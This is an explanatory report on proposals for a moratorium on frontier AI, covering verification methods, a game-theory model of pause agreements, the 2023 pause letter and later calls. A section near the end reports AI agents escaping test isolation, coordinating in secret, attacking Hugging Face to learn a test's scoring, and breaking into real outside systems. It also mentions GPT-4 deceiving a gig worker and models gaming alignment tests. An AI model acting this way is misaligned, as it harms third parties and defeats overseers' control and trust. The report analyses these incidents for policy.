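Power monitoring would therefore find frontier data centres but miss many smaller ones that matter. It also reveals little about what a known data centre is doing, since serving customers uses electricity too. Inspectors with access to the chips could look for patterns in power draw and memory traffic that distinguish training from ordinary use, but a skilled cheater might disguise these patterns.

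Most plans for checking AI training start with the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register that would track each chip from the factory to its user, with identity checks on buyers. This is fairly practical for new chips, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. It is much harder for chips already sold, and smuggled chips may have left no records.

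Even small gaps in the count of chips matter. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 99% of them. The remaining 100,000 could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Some of them might be in military data centres that no government would open to a rival. A country could track its own chips honestly and still be unable to prove that it had no others.

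Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the owners do with them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 methods by the lead author of the MIRI draft, describes a useful check in which inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would usually need a large cluster to get much out of it, and the large clusters would be monitored. The check fails if the team also has a large hidden cluster.

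If the parties don't trust any of these methods, they can switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be simple to verify, but the owners would lose all the income from running existing models on the chips.

### Watching the researchers

According to research cited by Scher, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need larger experiments, which are easier to detect, to learn which ideas are useful.

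Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to an informant's family.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on the project's size. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 200 workers has an 87% chance of exposure that year, while one with ten workers has about a 10% chance. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal people and watching them closely.

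Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they may interview chemical plant staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The version of MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would also monitor certain researchers' workplaces and whereabouts, and place permanent auditors in some organisations. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. But tracking scientists' movements is far more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression.

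AI systems could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its trade secrets. The company would still have to prove that it had submitted all its code, and inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

| Method | Best at finding | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | new chips that go astray | smuggled chips and many older ones |
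| Data-centre inspection | forbidden work on declared chips | undeclared sites |
| Power monitoring | large hidden data centres | small clusters, and the purpose of known ones |
| Whistleblowers | projects with many workers | small or closely guarded teams |
| Interviews and auditors | violations at known companies | good liars and unknown researchers |
| Tests of released models | unexplained jumps in ability | models that stay secret |

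These methods work better together, since a project large enough to be useful would have to avoid all of them. Making the research illegal would also deter most people. Scher roughly guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the earlier effort, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than six years to halve, instead of 7.6 months.

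Scher's estimate is speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. An AI system that can do the work needs no salary or laboratory, and anyone with the model can run more copies of it. A secret project would then need only chips, which is why Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Some of these checks will become harder if governments wait. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Several can be reversed. If states refuse inspections or companies successfully lobby against restrictions, a later government might change course. Barnett considers others almost impossible to undo, such as the discovery of more efficient training methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

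Deleting such a model would not solve the problem, because nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments that had been watching large training clusters would then have to watch almost every small one.

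As algorithms improve, inspectors would also have to monitor smaller clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what had taken 6 × 10²⁵ a year earlier. Advances in distributed training would also let a violator spread a large run over many small sites.

Barnett would let people keep using existing models, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. But the paper's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help develop directly harmful ones. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so the newest models may be close to meeting that definition, if they don't already, and the chance to stop before such models exist may be partly gone.

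The paper recommends that governments find out where chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. None of these measures would itself impose a halt. Barnett's employer already favours a halt, but a government that opposes one could still want most of these measures, for instance to enforce export controls.

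Barnett argues for acting early on the grounds that nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. This is a fair reason to start with measures that impose little burden, but it is less helpful for deciding on more burdensome ones, because it applies equally well every year.

### Gan's model of an agreement that runs out of time

Even good monitoring may not sustain a moratorium for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI, a leader and a follower six months behind. It calculates how long the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly carried on, and whether that time is enough for both to keep the agreement.

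The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, meaning the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, and *a* is constant, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Suppose diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. Then *T* is ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months, twice the original lead. The last stretch is slow because the follower has to cover most of it by its own research. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also starts from 12 months. That figure and the six-month lag come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not measurements.

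Gan then assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other never responds, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. The payoffs assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. When the chance of this is *q*, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which equals the 2.5 from honest pausing when *q* is about 32%. So inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in three to make cheating worse than pausing honestly.

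That is a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two thirds of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching it would need six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example this would cost more than three times what the country gains from the agreement.

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up sooner. Inspectors then have less time to detect the cheating and must look harder to keep the same 32% chance of catching it.

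| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement, even though the follower is still as far behind as on the first day. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a pause lasts five years.

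Shared safety research would make a joint pause safer if both countries did the same amount and could verify it. Each would then gain more from the pause and have less reason to cheat. In Gan's simulation, this research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 32% over a 36-month pause. The same reduction would lower the assumed 10% risk to 6.8%, which extends the agreement to 25.5 months. This assumes that checking the safety research adds nothing to the cost of monitoring, though some of the gain would remain if the cost rose modestly.

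Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends the agreement to 31.8 months. Deterrence still holds at that point, because a follower that started cheating later would not catch up before the leader restarted as planned at month 36. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day.

Gan's payoffs and costs are illustrative, and changing them shifts the dates a lot. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the baseline falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement to work at the baseline cost. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate cheating than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't believable at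 first. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

It is also somewhat unclear what the follower would gain by cheating. Gan counts the follower as successful once it passes the level where the leader stopped. But in the same simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. If only that milestone matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. Gan's assumption fits better if even a short lead would let the follower do lasting damage, for example by disabling the leader's data centres.

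Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but negotiators could try to limit it. If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, the time needed to catch up would no longer shrink, so this would not limit how long the agreement could last. Catching up would also take somewhat longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes that computing power keeps growing during that time. Restricting chip production would therefore help a moratorium last and leave inspectors with fewer new chips to track. But it would be harder to negotiate, because countries want more chips to run the AI they already have.

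## The 2023 letter: what it asked for and what followed

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a "verifiable" pause. The letter is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It is about 600 words long and doesn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. Research on verifying AI agreements had barely begun at the time.

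### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

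Other AI research would continue, with more of it aimed at making existing systems safer and easier to understand. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

In support, the letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute. The signatories wrote that "that point is now."

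It is unclear what would have ended the pause. On March 31, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute described a pause of six months. In April, its policy paper *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described one that would last until laboratories had protocols to ensure their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter's phrase "at least 6 months" fits both, but a six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, while one that depended on safety protocols might still be in force today. Neither version included a procedure for exceptions.

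The question-and-answer page suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by training compute, but didn't propose a number. The policy paper cited an estimate that GPT-4 took about 8 times as much compute as the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and 71 times as much as GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts GPT-4 at roughly 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under that limit, every other laboratory could have trained a model with up to about 8 times Minerva's compute without breaking the pause. In its first months, the pause would mainly have constrained OpenAI and anyone else about to pass GPT-4.

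The institute believed that the laboratories wanted to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In other words, it thought they were in an assurance game.

*Policymaking in the Pause* made seven recommendations to governments:

1. Require independent audits and certification before developers deploy high-risk systems.
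2. Make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment.
3. Set up national AI agencies.
4. Make developers liable for harm.
5. Require watermarks in models, so that developers can trace leaked copies.
6. Pay for more safety research.
7. Set standards for identifying AI-generated content.

Only the second proposal would have directly restricted training. Under it, chips would carry software that could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. The fifth responded to the online leak of Meta's LLaMA model that March. Under the sixth, any new national AI laboratory would reserve at least 25% of its resources for safety. The institute cited an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe, although private investment in AI had reached nearly $100 billion in 2022.

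The institute conceded that governments might not manage all this in six months, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations. Governments could have adopted all seven measures without a pause.

### Who signed, and how many

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Most other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By the end of March, the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

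The number of signatories is hard to establish. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on March 29, the day the letter became widely known. Two days later, Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000, but the policy paper in April gave over 20,000, and a study that spring gave over 50,000. The institute again reported "more than 30,000" in September, and its website showed 31,810 in August 2026. The higher early figures probably included names not yet checked.

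The signatures needed checking because someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters had added other people's names. They included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute tightened its process and announced that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but this assurance did not cover the rest of the list.

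The letter also drew criticism from opposite directions. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

### Why experts signed

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of these 143 people, 37 (26%) took part. The students spoke with 21 of them, and the rest answered online questionnaires.

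Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was unrealistic or the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

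More people wanted a pause than expected one to happen. Peter Reiner, a professor who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be "particularly wise" to step back. James Koppel, a programming researcher, went further than the letter and thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to examine OpenAI's data and methods, but did not want the company to stop its work.

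The signatories all believed that companies were moving too fast. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted the attention of regulators or the public. Many worried most about problems that were already visible, such as misinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

The sample was small and far from random, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. If one in ten early signatories had confidently expected a pause, even a random sample of 21 would have had about an 11% chance of including none of them. Most of the interviews also took place a month or more after the letter came out, when it was clear that the laboratories weren't stopping, so some people may have remembered their expectations as lower than they were.

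Still, the study is good evidence that a signature didn't always mean support for the policy. The letter is better evidence that many experts were worried than that over 30,000 people, or even its expert signatories, wanted this particular moratorium.

### What the laboratories did

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no immediate comment, according to Fortune. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, soon said he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Anthropic replied through a spokesperson but did not pause.

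At an MIT event in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that safety needed more rigour as models improved, but said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. An earlier draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said it was not and "won't for some time". In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months.

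If that was accurate, OpenAI largely did what the signatories wanted without agreeing to it. But by Altman's account, OpenAI already wasn't training GPT-5 when the letter came out, so the letter wasn't the reason. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, seven months before the letter, and OpenAI spent much of that time testing and refining it. Altman also said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues, and a limit on training larger models would not have covered all of them.

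Google announced on May 10, 2023 that it was training Gemini, and presented the finished models that December. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4. At least one leading company was therefore very probably training a model above the proposed limit during the six months.

Developers continued to release new models after the letter. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat the original GPT-4 on many tests. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, took roughly 43 times the estimated compute of GPT-4.

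Musk was the most awkward case. He incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on March 9, 2023, almost two weeks before the date on the letter, so the pause's failure was not his reason for founding it. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so training it would not have broken the pause. But a halt at the frontier would have helped a company that was just starting, and critics reasonably questioned his motives. Few of the other signatories had anything comparable to gain, so this criticism applies much less to them.

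By May 30, the Future of Life Institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", as it wrote in *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023). The six months ended on September 22.

| What the signatories wanted | Where it stood on September 22, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Laboratories stop training systems above GPT-4 | no agreement, and Google had been training Gemini |
| Governments impose a moratorium if laboratories don't | no government had done so |
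| Shared safety protocols with outside audits | voluntary promises from fifteen companies |
| New regulators and tracking of computing power | hearings, draft laws and a British taskforce |

### What governments did, and what the letter can explain

*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), a press release from the institute, credited the letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk". It noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings and the White House had convened emergency meetings. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, wrote that "no new laws have passed" and that no major company had committed to revealing what data it trained on. China's rules on generative AI had taken effect that August, but they governed services offered to the public and did not limit the size of training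 runs.

Governments took further steps on AI that autumn, though none stopped a training run. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years earlier. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had already made AI a common topic of conversation, and GPT-4 would have worried politicians anyway. The letter was partly a response to those releases too, so the hearings and summits that followed it are weak evidence of its influence.

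The case that the letter had influence is stronger where officials mentioned it themselves. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, cited it within days when urging countries to carry out UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act referred to it in their own call for a world summit on AI. They found parts of it alarmist but shared the signatories' concern about the pace of development. These responses show that the letter drew politicians' attention, but not that it changed any law.

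There is even less evidence that the letter slowed the laboratories. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had become more cautious, but conceded that it was impossible to know. No leading company announced that it was delaying a model because of the letter. A company might have kept such a delay quiet because of its investors, so a small effect is possible, but Google's progress on Gemini makes a large one unlikely.

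The letter failed to win its main demand, but it did fairly well by the aims that many of its signatories described. The investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, said he had supported it to make experts' fears known and see how people would respond, and he called the results "mindblowing".

### What the public thinks

In 2023 polls, Americans broadly supported slowing AI development, but fewer supported a pause. In April, about half of adults polled by the research group Rethink Priorities supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, and a quarter opposed it. That summer, more than 70% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, supported slowing development.

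The pattern looks similar in 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About half put a similar priority on promoting innovation, and slightly fewer on competing with China, which President Trump has given as a reason not to slow down.

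But someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want stricter rules or better protection for workers rather than a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A moratorium on frontier training falls between slowing and stopping, since it would stop one kind of development and leave the rest alone. A pollster measuring support for a moratorium would have to explain that, and the answers would probably depend on whether the question mentioned medical benefits, China or the risk of losing control of AI.

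The questions also differ too much between years for the answers to show a trend. Public concern was already high in 2023, so the incidents of 2026 can't fully explain that year's figures.

### Later calls for a moratorium

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025 asked for a prohibition tied to conditions instead of a date. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies made a more cautious request. They called for an international framework that could slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026). They wanted tools to verify that a slowdown was happening and rules that would bind every company at the same time (Fortune, 2026). The signatories of the 2023 letter had assumed the laboratories could arrange the means to slow down themselves.

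In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Altman and Musk publicly supported him, according to AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Governments could introduce both measures without a moratorium.

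Civil society groups wanted much more. On September 29 they called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, in a statement reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports more than 60 supporters, working on subjects such as digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment. They object to fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs, and also cite experts' warnings about a threat to humanity's existence. In 2023, people who worried about present harms had often criticised the pause letter for neglecting them. By 2026 some groups with those concerns were asking for a stricter moratorium.

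| | 2023 letter | September 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | development, deployment and sale of frontier AI |
| Who should act | laboratories, then governments if they failed | governments, companies and investors at once |
| When it would end | after at least six months | when five conditions are met |
| Existing frontier models | stay in use | companies stop deploying and selling them |

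The conditions are:

- independent certification of advanced models before release, including ways to contain them and shut them down
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI improving itself faster than people can contain it
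- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, including health and finance

Governments could put most of these conditions into law, so it would be fairly easy to tell whether they had been met, which is an advantage over waiting for scientific consensus. But passing a law on disclosure or liability doesn't make a model safe. The US pause on virus research had the same weakness, because it ended when the government adopted a policy. The certification requirement is the main protection against ending this moratorium too early, and it depends on tests that can detect a dangerous model.

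The statement defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm. This definition is even harder to apply than "more powerful than GPT-4" because it doesn't name a model for comparison or specify who judges the potential for harm. A company could argue that its chatbot falls outside the definition, while a regulator could apply it to nearly every large model on sale.

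The appeal to investors is new. The signatories ask them to pause financing for frontier AI, disclose how much they have at stake and press the companies they own to stop. If only some investors agreed, companies could raise money from the rest, so the signatories also want governments to halt the financing by law.

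## Whether the dangers justify a pause

The popularity of a moratorium doesn't settle whether it would be a good idea. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute made an argument that comes down to four steps:

1. AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 may cause grave harm.
2. Their makers can't reliably understand or control them.
3. If laboratories stopped training larger systems for a while, people would use the time to reduce the danger.
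4. So laboratories should stop until people have reduced it.

The conclusion also assumes that a pause wouldn't do more harm than good by helping competitors, storing up progress or delaying benefits. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe if training continues, *f* the fraction of that risk a pause would remove, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile when

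*r* × *f* × *L* > *C*

If the risk of catastrophe (*r*) is 5% and a pause removes one fiftieth of that risk (*f*), the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, that saves 8 million lives on average. But if *f* is zero, a pause doesn't reduce the risk, however large *r* is.

### Whether the danger was near

In April 2023 Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, recorded a conversation opposing the pause. According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun had no doubt that machines would surpass people in every field within a few decades. But he thought it was too early to discuss their safety, which he compared to designing seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. He pointed out that language models were trained on about a trillion words, which a person reading eight hours a day would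 need 22,000 years to get through, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

Models need more words to learn from than a teenager does. This shows that they learn inefficiently, but it doesn't limit what they can do once they have learned, and the inefficiency may not matter to a company that can afford to train on a trillion words.

Ng said that an AI could escape human control only if it outwitted billions of people, which he thought implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. The following week, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he complained that people who forecast such unlikely scenarios had "stoked widespread fear".

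LeCun expected society to make AI safe the way it made cars safe. Early cars had bad brakes and no seat belts, and people added safety measures as the problems became clear. This approach works if people can still learn from an accident after it happens. Ng accepted that gene splicing was different and praised the Asilomar rules, because even the most powerful government can't switch off an escaped germ. But he thought AI was more like cars, because governments can make companies shut down their servers.

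So the case for a pause depends a good deal on whether people can undo an AI failure. Ng's answer works for models that stay on a company's servers, but Meta's LLaMA had leaked the month before. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that a model based on LLaMA could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. LLaMA was too weak to be very dangerous, but no government could have recalled the leaked copies.

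The Future of Life Institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people, but thought the implications were profound if it was right. That is a fair reason for some precaution, but it doesn't show how much is justified, because the same argument applies to any possible disaster that is bad enough.

### Harms that had already arrived

Other critics accepted that AI was harmful but thought the institute had picked the wrong harms. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that companies were already exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They blamed the people and corporations that used the systems, and thought talk of "powerful digital minds" hid that responsibility. They wanted laws that made companies disclose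 their training data and held them accountable for their systems' output.

Narayanan and Kapoor paired each of the letter's worries with a problem they considered more real:

- The institute feared floods of propaganda, but they thought spreading disinformation was harder than writing it. They worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.
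- The institute asked whether machines should take all the jobs. They expected a subtler shift of power from workers to companies, and cited people who had filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour.
- The institute feared losing control of civilisation. They feared that hackers would take over AI assistants and steal personal data or shut down systems, which needed no advance in AI.

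Critics who pointed to present harms were right that a training pause was a poor remedy for them. GPT-4 would have stayed in use, and pay would not have risen for artists or the workers who filter content. But present harms don't make future ones less likely, so the objection doesn't refute the first step of the argument for a pause.

Gebru and colleagues also slightly overstated their case when they claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The institute had asked for liability, audits and watermarks, and the critics themselves supported watermarks. But the institute had not mentioned low wages or the unpaid use of artists' work, which were central to their complaint.

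The charge that the letter distracted politicians is harder to judge. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act nine months later, so worry about future AI at least didn't stop them from regulating existing AI.

People can also distrust AI companies without believing in superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the "eccentric way" a few companies pursue AI and thinks innovation could continue safely if they changed their approach.

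### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2023 there was only modest evidence that developers couldn't control their models. The institute cited a test in which GPT-4 tricked a gig worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Ng could counter that newer chat models produced much less toxic text than GPT-3.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In July of that year, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and counted more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

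LeCun argued in 2023 that AI would have no urge to dominate people, because that urge comes from being a social species. He may well be right, but an AI system can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, as these agents did when they attacked a real company over a test score.

Anthropic had a similar problem in four cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide this.

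In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed careless security, attributing the break-ins to the faulty setup "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later backed away from that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

The faulty setup explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

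The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of such behaviour in this test is probably between 11% and 35%.

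These tests are still a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers had asked for hacking and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict it. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other incident as serious as its original four. This is limited reassurance, because presumably very few of those models could reach the internet. Anthropic's first search had also missed one of the four, a January incident that nobody noticed until August.

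Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their tests. The letter's second step therefore looks much better supported than when the institute wrote it. Developers could explain these break-ins afterwards, but they didn't predict them.

### Low risk, but for how long

A model that breaks into a website is far less capable than one that could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training.

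This kind of reassurance is the least likely to last, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An assessment clears 90% of safe models, but it also clears 70% of dangerous ones. A favourable result then lowers the chance of danger only to 8%. If the assessment cleared just 5% of dangerous models, the same result would lower it to 0.6%.

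The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

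Better access alone won't solve this, because nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to game the test.

### What six months could buy

The third step of the argument, that people would use the time well, got the least attention in 2023. Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the letter, thought the time would let regulation catch up, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that a friend signed for a more modest reason. Academics had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT that became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months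 later.

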